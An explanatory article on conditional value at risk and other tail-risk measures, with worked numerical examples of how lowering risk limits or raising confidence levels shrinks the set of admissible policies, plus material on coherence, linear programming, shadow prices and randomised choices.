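# Tail-risk limits: how conditional value at risk and stricter tolerances determine which policies are admissible

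## What are a tail measure, a risk limit and an admissible policy?

A tail-risk limit is a rule that forbids any course of action whose worst outcomes are too bad on average, however good its expected result. Banks and insurers work under such limits, engineers use similar ones, and some builders of learning systems apply them to the behaviour their systems learn. Stating such a limit requires a tail measure, which is a number that summarises the worst outcomes, and a risk limit, which is the highest value allowed for that number. An admissible policy is a course of action whose tail measure stays within the risk limit.

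A policy is any decision or decision rule that someone can put into effect, such as a portfolio, a regulation, a controller for a machine or a trained model ready for release. It can fix every action in advance or respond to new information, as when a refinery sets next month's output after seeing this month's weather. Each policy has a loss, written L, that is unknown when the policy is chosen. Larger values of L are worse, and negative values are gains. The loss need not be measured in money. *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Rockafellar, 2007) includes pollution, safety hazards and failure to meet an obligation among the losses that the theory can handle.

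L can take many possible values, but a ceiling applies to one number, so the distribution of L must first be reduced to a single figure. Rockafellar finds the mean close to ridiculous as a safety requirement, since nobody would be content with a structure that is safe, or a firm that avoids bankruptcy, only on average. A limit on the largest possible loss can rule out every option, because no building, for example, withstands every conceivable earthquake. Tail measures lie between the mean and the largest possible loss.

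### VaR and CVaR on a hundred outcomes

If a policy has 100 equally likely outcomes, with a loss of 0 in 95 of them, 10 in four and 100 in one, its mean loss is 1.4.

Both common tail measures start from a confidence level, β, which is the share of cases outside the tail. With β = 0.95, the tail is the worst 5% of cases, which here are the four losses of 10 and the single loss of 100. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) gives the usual choices as 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99.

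Value at risk (VaR) is the smallest value that the loss stays at or below with probability at least β. In the example, the 95% VaR is 0 because the loss is 0 in 95 out of 100 cases. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean loss in the worst 1 − β share of cases, which here is (4 × 10 + 100) / 5 = 28.

If the worst outcome loses 1,000 instead of 100, VaR is still 0, because it only marks where the tail begins. CVaR rises to (4 × 10 + 1,000) / 5 = 208. At the same confidence level, CVaR is never below VaR, so a policy that satisfies a ceiling on CVaR also satisfies the same ceiling on VaR.

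A ceiling on VaR is equivalent to a chance constraint, an older and more familiar limit that caps the probability of a loss exceeding some threshold, for instance "the loss may exceed 0 in at most 5% of cases". As Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) set out in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, the probability of a loss above z is at most 1 − β exactly when the VaR at level β is at most z. Both versions of the earlier example, with worst losses of 100 and 1,000, satisfy the quoted constraint.

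The worst 5% of this distribution contains exactly five outcomes and ends at the edge of a group. With β = 0.97, the tail is the worst 3% of cases. Its boundary falls inside the group of four outcomes that lose 10, so VaR is 10. Neither of two simple averages gives the mean of this tail. Averaging all losses of 10 or more covers 5% of cases and gives 28 again, while averaging only losses above 10 covers 1% and gives 100.

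The remedy is to split the lump and take just enough of it to fill the tail. That means the loss of 100 and two of the four losses of 10, so CVaR is 120 / 3 = 40. Sarykalin and colleagues write the same calculation as a weighted average of VaR and the mean loss above VaR, where the weight on VaR is

(P(L ≤ VaR) − β) / (1 − β).

In the example the weight is (0.99 − 0.97) / 0.03 = 2/3, and 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 100 is again 40. The tail can also include only part of an outcome's probability. One of their illustrations has six equally likely scenarios and a tail of 5/12 of the probability, so the tail includes the two worst scenarios and half the probability of the third worst.

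This keeps CVaR from jumping as β changes. In the example, VaR jumps from 0 to 10 as β passes 0.95, and from 10 to 100 as β passes 0.99. CVaR rises continuously, from the mean loss when β is near 0 to the largest loss when β is near 1.

CVaR is most commonly also called expected shortfall, tail value at risk (or tail VaR) or average value at risk. Other names include mean shortfall, mean excess loss, conditional tail expectation and expected tail loss. In *Superquantile/CVaR Risk Measures*, Rockafellar and Royset prefer "superquantile", because CVaR is to VaR as a superquantile is to a quantile. Some authors use one of these names for the plain average of losses at or beyond VaR, without splitting the probability at VaR, and the figures can then differ when individual loss values have positive probability. Notation also varies, with many papers using α for the confidence level, and authors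 who measure gains rather than losses reverse the signs.

### The minimisation formula

One can compute CVaR without first finding out where the tail begins. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that

CVaR = min over ζ of { ζ + E[max(L − ζ, 0)] / (1 − β) }.

Here ζ (zeta) is a trial threshold, which may be any number. The term max(L − ζ, 0) is the amount by which the loss exceeds ζ, or zero if it does not, and E is the mean over all outcomes. Dividing by 1 − β turns this mean into an average per outcome in the tail. The formula uses the threshold that makes the total as small as possible.

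For the distribution above, with β = 0.95, a few trial thresholds give these values:

| Threshold ζ | Mean overshoot | Mean overshoot ÷ 0.05 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.40 | 48 | 47 |
| 0 | 1.40 | 28 | 28 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 23 | 28 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 18 | 28 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 16 | 36 |

The minimum is 28, the CVaR found by hand. The total is flat between 0 and 10 because exactly 5% of cases lie above any threshold in that range, so raising ζ by 1 adds 1 to the first term and takes 0.05 / 0.05 = 1 off the second. Raising the threshold lowers the total below 0, where every case exceeds it, and increases the total above 10, where at most one case in a hundred does. The lowest threshold that gives the minimum is always the VaR, here 0, so a single minimisation yields both measures. With a worst loss of 1,000, the total at ζ = 0 becomes 10.4 / 0.05 = 208, as before.

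Conditional value at risk is practical for choosing a policy as well as measuring its risk, because one search can cover policies and thresholds together. If there are finitely many scenarios and losses are linear in the decision, this search reduces to linear programming, which computers can solve at very large scale.

### Coherence

Many formulas could serve as a tail measure. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposes four properties that a sensible one should have, and calls measures with all four "coherent".

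Monotonicity requires that if one policy loses no more than another in every case, its measured risk is no higher. Translation invariance requires that adding a loss of 10 to every case raise measured risk by exactly 10. Foellmer and Weber's *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures* describes risk as the amount of money that must be added to a position to make it acceptable, so a position that loses 10 more in every case needs 10 more. Subadditivity requires that the risk of two positions together be no greater than the sum of their separate risks, so diversification is never penalized. Positive homogeneity requires that doubling every loss double the risk.

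CVaR has all four properties. VaR lacks subadditivity. The mean loss plus some multiple of the standard deviation, a very common safety margin, violates monotonicity. Suppose a policy never loses anything and has a 1% chance of gaining 100. Its mean loss is −1 and its standard deviation is about 9.9, so the mean plus one standard deviation is about 8.9. A policy that always yields 0 scores 0. The first policy therefore counts as riskier, though it can never do worse than the second.

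Coherence is a fairly weak requirement, though. Both the mean and the largest possible loss satisfy it, and these are the two extremes that CVaR was supposed to avoid. Rockafellar also notes that one of the axioms, positive homogeneity, has been questioned from several directions, and works with a wider definition that drops it.

### The constrained problem

With a measure in hand, the decision problem takes this form. Let x stand for a policy, X for the policies available before anyone thinks about tail risk, B(x) for the benefit of x and L(x) for its loss. Then:

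maximise B(x) over x in X, subject to CVaR of L(x) at level β ≤ ω.

The risk limit, ω (omega), is the largest value of the tail measure that the rule allows. The tolerance is the pair of β and ω. It becomes stricter when ω falls or when β rises, since a higher β restricts the average to a smaller and worse share of cases. The admissible set, usually called the feasible set in optimisation, consists of the policies in X that satisfy the risk limit and any other constraints. It may be empty or contain nearly all of X.

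In finance, B is typically the expected return, as in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* (2002), which uses the stocks of the S&P 100 as its case study. A planner can impose several limits at once, say one on the worst 10% of cases and a looser one on the worst 1%, to control the shape of the tail at more than one point.

The limit caps the mean loss in the worst cases, so a single loss can still exceed it. With β = 0.95 and ω = 30, the first policy above is admissible because its CVaR is 28, even though it has a one in a hundred chance of losing 100.

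This kind of tail limit is a hard constraint, so no gain elsewhere can make up for exceeding it. A penalty instead subtracts some multiple of the tail measure from the benefit, so a higher benefit can offset a higher tail measure. Suppose the policy with a CVaR of 28 has a benefit of 10, and the policy with a CVaR of 208 has a benefit of 50. Under a hard limit of 30, the second policy is inadmissible, and would be even with a benefit of 5,000. With a penalty of 0.1 per unit of CVaR, the first scores 10 − 2.8 = 7.2 and the second 50 − 20.8 = 29.2, so the second wins. At 0.5 per unit, the scores are −4 and −54, so the first wins, but a large enough benefit would put the second ahead again. A practical drawback of penalizing large costs, according to Rockafellar, is that it is hard to predict how a given schedule of penalties will shape the losses of the best-scoring policy.

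### Origins

People judged risky choices by their bad outcomes before any of this notation existed. Under the safety-first rule that the economist A. D. Roy proposed in 1952, an investor sets a minimum acceptable return and picks the portfolio with the smallest probability of falling below it. The rule minimises this probability rather than capping it and then pursuing some other goal.

The cap dates from the 1950s, when Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and Gifford Symonds were building a model for Standard Oil of New Jersey. The company had to schedule the making, storage and distribution of heating oil without knowing how cold the winter would be. They published the scheduling work in 1958 as *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*, and Charnes and Cooper set out the general method a year later in *Chance-Constrained Programming*.

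Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, recall how the chance constraint arose. The team first treated the problem as a game against nature, but the solution assumed a "clairvoyant malevolence" that did not seem to fit the weather. The company's stated policy was to meet all demand, but in some winters demand could exceed its resources. It turned out that this had already happened several times, and that only extraordinary measures outside the company's control had eased the shortage. The team therefore developed the chance constraint to express a policy as a rule that would hold "almost all, but not all, the time".

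Finance came to tail measures through VaR. By the late 1990s VaR was widely used, and regulators had written it into bank rules. When Artzner and colleagues set out their four properties, they tested existing methods against them, including quantile methods of the VaR type and the methods that American exchanges and securities regulators used to set margins. Rockafellar recalls that essentially no coherent measure of practical importance was known until work on CVaR supplied one.

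That work began with the 1999 paper by Rockafellar and Uryasev, which appeared in print in 2000. Its contribution was the minimisation formula, which made CVaR easy to optimise. The average of the worst losses was already in use as a measure. Rockafellar and Uryasev acknowledged similar constraints in the earlier literature on optimisation under uncertainty, and noted that insurers were already taking up CVaR. They tried the method on a portfolio of large-company shares, small-company shares and long-term government bonds, with normally distributed returns. They chose that case because the answer could be found by other means. When losses are normal and the required return binds, the portfolio with the lowest CVaR also has the lowest variance.

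The 1999 paper assumed that no single loss value has positive probability. Simulations and historical records violate this assumption because each consists of a finite list of scenarios. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, removed the assumption by splitting any probability concentrated at the boundary of the tail, and showed that CVaR remains coherent in the general case.

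## How does a stricter tolerance change which policies remain admissible?

A stricter tolerance can remove policies from the admissible set but never adds any. A planner can tighten the tolerance by lowering the risk limit ω or raising the confidence level β, and the two changes do not remove the same policies.

In an example with four policies, policy A always loses 1. Policy B loses 10 with probability 0.10, C loses 40 with probability 0.04, and D loses 400 with probability 0.005. B, C and D otherwise lose nothing. The benefits of A, B, C and D, counted separately from the losses, are 3, 6, 8 and 10, respectively.

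| Policy | Benefit | Mean loss | CVaR at 90% | CVaR at 95% | CVaR at 99% | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 8 | 1.6 | 16 | 32 | 40 | 40 |
| D | 10 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 200 | 400 |

At 95%, the tail of C consists of the 4% of cases in which it loses 40 and another 1% in which it loses nothing, so its CVaR is 0.04 × 40 / 0.05 = 32. At 99%, C loses 40 throughout the tail, so its CVaR is 40. A planner who looked only at averages would choose D, because benefit minus mean loss is 2 for A, 5 for B, 6.4 for C and 8 for D.

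### Lowering the risk limit

Suppose the planner fixes β at 95% and lowers ω step by step.

| Risk limit ω at 95% | Admissible policies | Best policy | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 or more | A, B, C, D | D | 10 |
| 32 to just under 40 | A, B, C | C | 8 |
| 10 to just under 32 | A, B | B | 6 |
| 1 to just under 10 | A | A | 3 |
| Below 1 | none | none | – |

The benefit falls in jumps as ω decreases. Lowering ω from 31 to 10 changes nothing, while lowering it from 10 to 9 halves the benefit. The benefit lost to a stricter tolerance therefore depends on which policies lie near the limit, and a planner cannot infer it from the size of the change in ω.

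A limit is slack if the planner would make the same choice without it, and binding if the choice would differ. A limit of 50 is slack here, since D satisfies it. Textbooks often call a limit binding only when the chosen policy meets it exactly, and with a short list of policies the two definitions can disagree. Under a limit of 36 the best policy is C, whose CVaR of 32 leaves 4 to spare, yet without the limit the planner would choose D. The disagreement disappears in convex problems, where the planner can move gradually from one policy to another and would use up any spare room. (In some markets no value of ω restrains a trader who is indifferent to very large losses.)

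The lowest attainable CVaR in the example is 1, the CVaR of A, so a limit below 1 rules out all policies, whatever their benefits. A planner can find this minimum in advance by minimising CVaR and ignoring benefit. The minimum can rise with β, so a limit that some policy satisfies at 90% may be impossible to meet at 99%. Including an option to do nothing does not guarantee an admissible policy. A flood authority that builds no defences still faces floods, and its losses may exceed the limit too.

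Demands can also conflict, as when an investor wants both a high return and a low CVaR. To handle a return target that no portfolio can reach, the case study *Basic CVaR Optimization Problem, Beyond Black-Litterman* adds a variable for the shortfall in mean return and minimises CVaR plus a penalty on each unit of shortfall. The program then always has a solution, and the investor can judge from the size of the shortfall how unrealistic the target was. However, the return target is no longer a hard constraint, and if the planner treated ω the same way, the tail limit would also become a penalty.

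### Raising the confidence level

Now suppose the planner holds ω at 20 and raises β. At 90%, all four policies are admissible, with D exactly at the limit. D's CVaR is 2 / (1 − β) as long as the tail contains all the cases in which it loses money, so any increase above 90% excludes it. C's CVaR is 1.6 / (1 − β) for β up to 96%, so it exceeds 20 once β exceeds 92%. Above 92%, only A and B remain admissible, and no further increase excludes them because neither can ever lose more than 20.

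Raising β removes the mildest cases from the tail. At 90%, every case in B's tail is a loss of 10, so removing some of them doesn't change the average. D's tail at 90% is made up of the 0.5% of cases in which it loses 400 and another 9.5% in which it loses nothing, so removing the cases without losses raises the average sharply. A higher β therefore has the most effect on policies with rare, very large losses, and it can exclude only policies whose largest possible loss exceeds ω. Lowering ω can also exclude B, whose losses are moderate and fairly frequent.

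CVaR never falls when β rises, so raising β, lowering ω, or doing both can remove policies from the admissible set but cannot add any. The best attainable benefit therefore cannot improve as the tolerance tightens. This assumes that the list of policies and their loss distributions stay the same. Revising the probabilities while tightening the limit can make a previously inadmissible policy admissible.

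When β and ω both rise, neither admissible set necessarily contains the other. Anderson, Xu and Zhang, in *Varying Confidence Levels for CVaR Risk Measures and Minimax Limits*, give the example of a planner choosing between keeping the 97.5% CVaR below $10,000 and keeping the 99% CVaR below $20,000. Add to the four policies a policy E that loses 25 with probability 0.10, so that its CVaR is 25 at all three levels in the table. A limit of 20 at 90% admits D and excludes E, while a limit of 40 at 99% excludes D and admits E. Neither limit can be called stricter without first specifying which kind of loss matters more.

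If losses are never negative, the CVaR at a higher level β′ is at most (1 − β) / (1 − β′) times the CVaR at β. This is because multiplying CVaR by 1 − β gives the tail's contribution to the mean loss, which cannot grow when the tail narrows. Between 97.5% and 99%, the factor is 2.5, so a limit of $10,000 at 97.5% permits a 99% CVaR of up to $25,000. To guarantee a 99% CVaR of no more than $20,000 using only a limit at 97.5%, a planner must set that limit at most at $8,000. D reaches the maximum increase between 95% and 99%, where the factor is 5 and its CVaR rises from 40 to 200.

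Such a conversion may be useful in practice because sample estimates of CVaR usually become less reliable as the confidence level β approaches 1. Anderson and colleagues propose solving the problem at a lower confidence level with a correspondingly lower limit, and in their numerical tests this could give better overall performance.

### The approach to worst-case planning

As β rises, CVaR approaches the largest possible loss. Once β is 99.5% or higher, the whole tail of D consists of losses of 400, and the CVaR of each of the four policies already equals its largest loss in the table. The rule "CVaR at most ω" then means "no possible loss above ω", which is the kind of constraint studied in robust optimisation.

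As β approaches 1, the probabilities of the outcomes stop affecting CVaR. If D lost 400 with a probability of one in a billion, a high enough β would still give it a CVaR of 400. Whether a policy is admissible then depends on which outcomes the planner counts as possible. The planner can be less strict about this when β is 95%, because an outcome with a probability of one in a billion barely affects the average over the worst 5% of cases unless the loss is enormous.

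Losses that vary continuously usually approach the worst case without reaching it. In an example from Anderson and colleagues, the planner chooses an exposure x between 0 and 1, and the loss is x times a random number between 0 and 1. Values near 1 are uncommon, since the density falls in a straight line from 2 at zero to 0 at one. The CVaR works out at

x × (1 − ⅔ √(1 − β)).

With a limit of 0.6, the largest admissible exposure falls from about 0.76 at β = 90% to 0.71 at 95%, 0.64 at 99% and 0.604 at 99.99%. Under a worst-case rule, it is 0.6. Shrinking the tail a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, reduces the gap between CVaR and the largest loss by a factor of ten.

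How quickly the gap closes depends on how much probability lies near the worst outcome. Suppose the probability of a loss within distance d of the largest is at least K × d^τ, for some positive constants K and τ and for all small d. Anderson and colleagues prove that, for β close enough to 1, the gap is then at most

τ / (1 + τ) × ((1 − β) / K)^(1/τ).

In the exposure example with x = 1, both K and the largest loss are 1, τ is 2, and the bound is exact. A larger τ means that near-worst outcomes are rarer. With τ = 4, making the tail a hundred times narrower reduces the bound only by a factor of about 3.2. If the same K and τ work for every policy, CVaR approaches the worst case uniformly, so a planner can know in advance how far a CVaR limit is from a worst-case limit across the whole admissible set. K and τ then also bound the difference in the objective between the best policies under the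 two limits, provided the constraints leave some slack.

Many standard models have no largest loss. If losses follow a normal distribution, CVaR equals the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, as Sarykalin and colleagues set out. The multiple is about 2.06 at 95%, 2.67 at 99% and 3.37 at 99.9%. It grows slowly but without bound, so for any fixed ω, a high enough β makes every policy with normally distributed losses inadmissible. Under worst-case planning, no such policy is admissible unless the planner first decides to ignore some outcomes.

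### The linear programme

A planner with four policies can calculate the CVaR of each and compare them, but an investor who can divide money among a hundred shares has infinitely many policies and needs a way to search through them without calculating every CVaR.

The minimisation formula for CVaR supplies one. Suppose there are J equally likely scenarios, and let L_j(x) be the loss of policy x in scenario j. Uryasev, in *Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR)*, replaces the condition that CVaR be at most ω with the following inequalities:

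ζ + (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_J) / ((1 − β) J) ≤ ω,

z_j ≥ L_j(x) − ζ and z_j ≥ 0, for every scenario j.

The program's variables are the policy, the threshold ζ and the numbers z_j. Each z_j represents the overshoot in scenario j, the amount by which the loss exceeds ζ. Setting z_j above the true overshoot is allowed but has no benefit, because it only makes the first inequality harder to satisfy.

This replacement is exact because CVaR is the minimum of the first inequality's left-hand side over all thresholds. CVaR is therefore at most ω exactly when some threshold makes the left-hand side at most ω, and the program needs to find only one such threshold. For policy C at 95%, a threshold of 0 gives a total of 32, which proves that C satisfies a limit of 35. If the limit is slack, several thresholds may satisfy the inequality, so the one in the solution need not be the VaR.

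If the losses and the benefit are linear in x, and linear inequalities describe the available policies, the problem is a linear programme. A thousand scenarios add 1,001 variables and 1,001 inequalities, not counting the conditions z_j ≥ 0. Uryasev describes the method as suitable for problems with more than a million instruments and scenarios. If the losses are convex in x but not linear, the problem is a convex programme, for which efficient methods also exist.

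Fixing ζ beforehand turns the CVaR limit into a cap on the mean overshoot above that threshold, a kind of constraint that researchers in finance had studied since the 1970s. Uryasev cites a result by Carlos Testuri and himself that any policy optimal under a CVaR limit is also optimal under a cap on mean overshoot for some threshold, and that any policy optimal under such a cap is also optimal under a CVaR limit for some confidence level. The CVaR form is convenient because the planner doesn't need to know the threshold.

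### Several limits at once

A planner who sets limits at several confidence levels gives each level its own threshold and overshoot variables in the programme. Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev developed this approach in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, their case study on the shares of the S&P 100, an index of large American companies.

Suppose the planner requires a CVaR of at most 20 at 90% and at most 40 at 99%. Of the policies A to E, the 90% limit excludes only E and the 99% limit excludes only D. That leaves A, B and C, of which C is the best. The 90% limit controls fairly common losses, and the 99% limit excludes policies like D that meet the 90% limit but have rare, enormous losses.

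An additional limit may have no effect. If losses are never negative and CVaR at 90% is limited to 20, CVaR at 99% cannot exceed 200, so a 99% limit of 200 or more is redundant. A 99% limit of 20 or less makes the 90% limit redundant, because CVaR at 90% cannot exceed CVaR at 99%. Both limits can matter only if the 99% limit is between 20 and 200.

### The frontier and the shadow price

The frontier is the graph of the best attainable benefit at each value of ω. For the four policies, it is a staircase with steps at 1, 10, 32 and 40. In a convex problem, it is a curve that rises and gradually flattens as ω loosens.

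The problem is convex if the planner can choose any policy between two available ones, the loss in each scenario is convex in the policy, and the benefit is concave. Linear losses and benefits meet the last two conditions. If an investor splits money equally between the best portfolio under a limit of 10 and the best under a limit of 30, the combined portfolio has a CVaR of at most 20 and a benefit at least equal to the average of the two. The best portfolio under a limit of 20 must therefore do at least as well as that average. The same reasoning holds for other limits and splits, so the frontier never falls below the straight line between any two of its points.

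The slope of the frontier is the shadow price, the gain in the objective from loosening the limit by one small unit. It is zero where the limit is slack. Because the frontier flattens as ω rises, the shadow price never falls as the planner tightens the limit, so each further unit of tightening reduces the objective by at least as much as the last. If the frontier is a staircase, the shadow price is zero along each step and has no finite value at the edge, where a tiny change in ω causes a jump in benefit.

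Uryasev gives a numerical example in which 30 stocks from the S&P 100 are used to track the index. The program minimised the portfolio's mean deviation from the index, in either direction, over 600 days of prices. A CVaR limit at the 90% level capped the portfolio's average shortfall against the index on the worst tenth of those days. Any loss of performance from a stricter limit therefore appears as a larger mean deviation.

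| CVaR limit ω | Mean deviation | Added deviation per percentage point of tightening |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.718% | – |
| 1% | 0.825% | 0.11 |
| 0.5% | 1.114% | 0.58 |
| 0.3% | 1.280% | 0.83 |
| 0.1% | 1.481% | 1.01 |

The limit was slack at 2% and binding at 1% and below. The last column approximates the shadow price, calculated from the reported deviations, and rises with each stricter tolerance. Its first figure is low partly because the limit was slack for part of the range between 2% and 1%.

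The limit was binding in the solution at 0.5%, where the shortfall averaged 0.5% over the tail, the worst 60 of the 600 days. The shortfall exceeded the VaR of about 0.154% on 54 of those days, averaging 0.538%. It equalled the VaR on 14 more days, six of which were counted to complete the tail.

The limits held only on the days used to choose the portfolio. Over the next 100 days, the CVaR of the shortfall was 4.89% for the portfolio with the slack limit and 1.89% for the one with the strictest limit. Mean deviation on those days also fell as the limit tightened, from 2.73% to 0.80%. Uryasev warns, however, that this improvement did not appear in some other datasets.

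### Equivalence with a penalty

In a convex problem, a planner can reach the same policies by penalising CVaR instead of limiting it. If λ is the shadow price at a limit ω, the policy that is best under that limit also maximises the benefit minus λ times CVaR, provided some policy has a CVaR strictly below ω. This holds because the tangent to the frontier at ω has slope λ, and the frontier, which only flattens as the limit loosens, never rises above its tangent. For the index tracker, a penalty that reproduces the 0.5% limit must lie between about 0.58 and 0.83 units of deviation per unit of CVaR, the average slopes of the frontier on either side of that limit.

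*Basic CVaR Optimization Problem, Beyond Black-Litterman* lists three ways to trace the frontier between mean return and CVaR. An investor can minimise CVaR for each required return, maximise return for each CVaR limit, or minimise CVaR plus a penalty for missing a target return. If no portfolio can reach the target in the third method, the shortfall is the target minus the mean return, so the method trades return against CVaR at a fixed rate.

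The equivalence fails for the four policies. At 95%, their penalised scores are:

- 3 − λ for A,
- 6 − 10λ for B,
- 8 − 32λ for C,
- 10 − 40λ for D.

C beats D only if λ is above 0.25, and it beats B only if λ is below about 0.09. No penalty satisfies both conditions, so a planner using a penalty never chooses C, even though C is the best choice under any limit from 32 to just under 40. As λ increases from zero, the planner switches from D to B at about 0.13 and then to A at about 0.33. In the graph of benefit against CVaR, C lies below the straight line from B to D, and a planner using a penalty can select only points on the upper edge of the whole set.

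### Choosing a policy at random

A planner may also choose between policies at random. Under a CVaR limit of 20 at 95%, the best single policy is B, which has a benefit of 6 and a CVaR of 10, half the limit. If the planner chooses D with probability p and B otherwise, the CVaR of this lottery is 10 + 39p for p up to about 0.53. It reaches 20 when p is 10/39, or about 0.256, and the mean benefit is then about 7.03. No other lottery over the four policies has a higher mean benefit within the limit.

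D can therefore still be selected through the lottery, although the limit excludes it as a policy on its own. The lottery loses 400 with a probability of about 0.0013 and 10 with a probability of about 0.074, so most of its 5% tail consists of losses of 10. If the draw selects D, however, the planner carries out a policy with a CVaR of 40. This is permitted if the limit applies before the draw but not if it applies afterwards, so anyone who writes a tail limit for a decision rule with a random element has to specify when the limit applies.

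A lottery can also exceed a CVaR limit that each of its policies meets, so checking the policies separately is not enough. Policy B has a 95% CVaR of 10. So does a policy F that loses 20 with probability 0.025 and nothing otherwise, because half of its worst 5% of cases lose 20 and the other half lose nothing. An even lottery between B and F loses 20 with probability 0.0125 and 10 with probability 0.05. Its worst 5% of cases include all of the losses of 20 and three-quarters of the losses of 10, so its CVaR is 12.5. The CVaR rises because losses of 10 from B replace the zero losses in F's tail.

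These results are consistent with the convexity of CVaR, which means that the CVaR of a half-and-half combination is at most the average of the two CVaRs. This limit applies to splitting a budget between two investments, but not to choosing one of them at random. Suppose B and D are investments that the planner can scale down, and that their losses never occur together. Putting half the budget into each produces a loss of 5 with probability 0.10 and a loss of 200 with probability 0.005. The 95% CVaR is 24.5, slightly below 25, the average of 10 and 40. Tossing a coin to choose one investment for the whole budget gives a CVaR of 29.5. The average benefit is 8 in both cases.

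Splitting the budget between two investments adds the losses of the two halves in each case, so one half softens a bad outcome for the other. Tossing a coin to choose one investment leaves every loss at full size and adds uncertainty about which investment the planner will hold. Acciaio and Svindland (2013) explain the contrast this way in *Are law-invariant risk functions concave on distributions?* and prove that CVaR is concave when lotteries are mixed, meaning that the CVaR of the mixture is at least the weighted average of the separate CVaRs.

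The minimisation formula gives a direct reason for both properties. With the threshold held fixed, the formula's total is a plain average over outcomes, so the total for an even lottery is the average of the totals for its two components:

| Threshold | Total for B | Total for F | Total for an even lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 12.5 |

Taken separately, B does best with a threshold of 10 and F with a threshold of 0, and each has a CVaR of 10. The lottery has to use one threshold for both, so its CVaR is higher than 10. If the planner instead splits the budget evenly between B and F, the threshold can be set halfway, at 5. The overshoot in each case is then no larger than the average of the separate overshoots, so the CVaR of the split is at most 10.

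Few measures avoid this conflict. Acciaio and Svindland show that, among convex risk measures that depend only on the distribution of losses and satisfy a mild continuity condition, only the mean loss, up to a constant, is also convex for lotteries. They also construct coherent measures that are not concave for lotteries. A lottery between two policies that satisfy a VaR limit always satisfies it too, because its probability of exceeding ω is an average of theirs, but splitting a budget between them can break the limit.

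Because CVaR is concave in the probabilities of a lottery, a lottery's CVaR is never below that of its least risky component. Every admissible lottery must therefore include at least one policy that is admissible by itself, so no lottery between C and D can satisfy a limit of 20 at 95%. For the same reason, a planner whose only aim is to minimise CVaR gains nothing from randomising. The lottery between B and D helps because the planner is maximising benefit and B's CVaR is below the limit.

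Randomising also helps because there is no policy between B and D. If the problem is convex, the planner can replace any lottery with the average of its policies, which has at least as much benefit and no higher CVaR. Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016), in *“Dice”-sion making under uncertainty*, prove the corresponding result for minimising risk, that a fixed decision is optimal if both the risk measure and the set of available decisions are convex. They also find that for most common risk measures, randomising has no advantage even when the set is not convex.

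Under some risk measures, but not CVaR, a coin toss between two projects can score as less risky than the best single project, even when each of the two scores worse than it. In one example, a manager chooses among five projects, each with two equally likely values, and measures risk as the mean squared shortfall below the average value, minus that average. The best single project scores −0.53. Two others score −0.52 and −0.15, but a coin toss between them scores −0.57, and the best lottery scores −0.69.

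Uncertainty about the probabilities changes the result for CVaR too. In another version of the example, the manager knows only a range for each project's probabilities, with a cap on the total error across all five projects, and wants the highest expected value under the least favourable combination. That worst-case expected value is 0.50 million dollars for the best single project and 1.48 million for a lottery over three projects, because the errors can no longer all fall on the one project that the manager is certain to choose. Delage and colleagues prove that, for every risk measure that is averse to such uncertainty and satisfies a mild continuity condition, there is some problem in which a lottery does better than any single choice. A planner who judges CVaR by the worst of several plausible distributions may therefore be able to reduce this worst-case CVaR with a random draw, provided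 that the true distribution does not depend on the outcome of the draw.

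## Why limit the average of the worst losses and not their probability?

A planner who wants to avoid large losses could cap their probability. Suppose a rule allows a policy to lose more than 5 in at most 5% of cases, which is the same as a VaR limit of 5 at 95%.

| Policy | Benefit | Loss and its probability | VaR at 95% | VaR at 99% | CVaR at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1, always | 1 | 1 | 1 |
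| B | 6 | 10, in 10% of cases | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 8 | 40, in 4% of cases | 0 | 40 | 32 |
| D | 10 | 400, in 0.5% of cases | 0 | 0 | 40 |

The rule admits A, C and D and excludes only B, which can never lose more than 10. Raising the confidence level β to 99% also excludes C. The planner chooses D at either level because it has the highest benefit, and D remains admissible until β passes 99.5%. A CVaR limit of 5 at the 95% level admits only A.

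VaR ignores the size of a breach, so D would still be admissible if it lost 400,000 instead of 400. Rockafellar objects that a confidence level alone does not show whether a breach is "merely inconvenience or a disaster". A loose enough CVaR limit also admits D, but under any given limit D becomes inadmissible once its loss is large enough.

A planner can also meet a VaR limit by making losses rarer and larger. Suppose a contract turns B's 10% chance of losing 10 into a 4% chance of losing 25. The mean loss is still 1. The 95% VaR falls from 10 to 0, so the altered policy is admissible, but its CVaR doubles from 10 to 20. The economists Suleyman Basak and Alexander Shapiro proved that an investor under a VaR limit may choose larger losses in the worst cases than an investor with no limit.

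### Diversification and the shape of the admissible set

Two independent projects with the same losses as C each have a 95% VaR of 0. The probability that at least one of them fails is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so the VaR of the two together is 40. Two departments could therefore each meet a VaR limit of 5 while the firm as a whole is far above it. VaR is not subadditive, which means that the VaR of a combination can exceed the sum of the separate VaRs. The CVaR of the two projects together is about 41, well below 64, the sum of their separate CVaRs.

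The same thing happens when a planner divides one budget between the two projects. If the first receives a share x, its failure costs 40x, and the failure of the second costs 40(1 − x). A VaR limit of 5 at 95% admits only splits that give one project at least 87.5% of the budget. The smaller project then costs at most 5 if it fails alone, so the loss exceeds 5 only if the larger project fails, which happens in 4% of cases. In a more even split, either failure causes a loss above 5, and the probability of such a loss rises to 7.84%, above the 5% allowed. A CVaR limit of 25 at 95%, by contrast, admits only splits that give the first project between about 31% and 69% of the budget.

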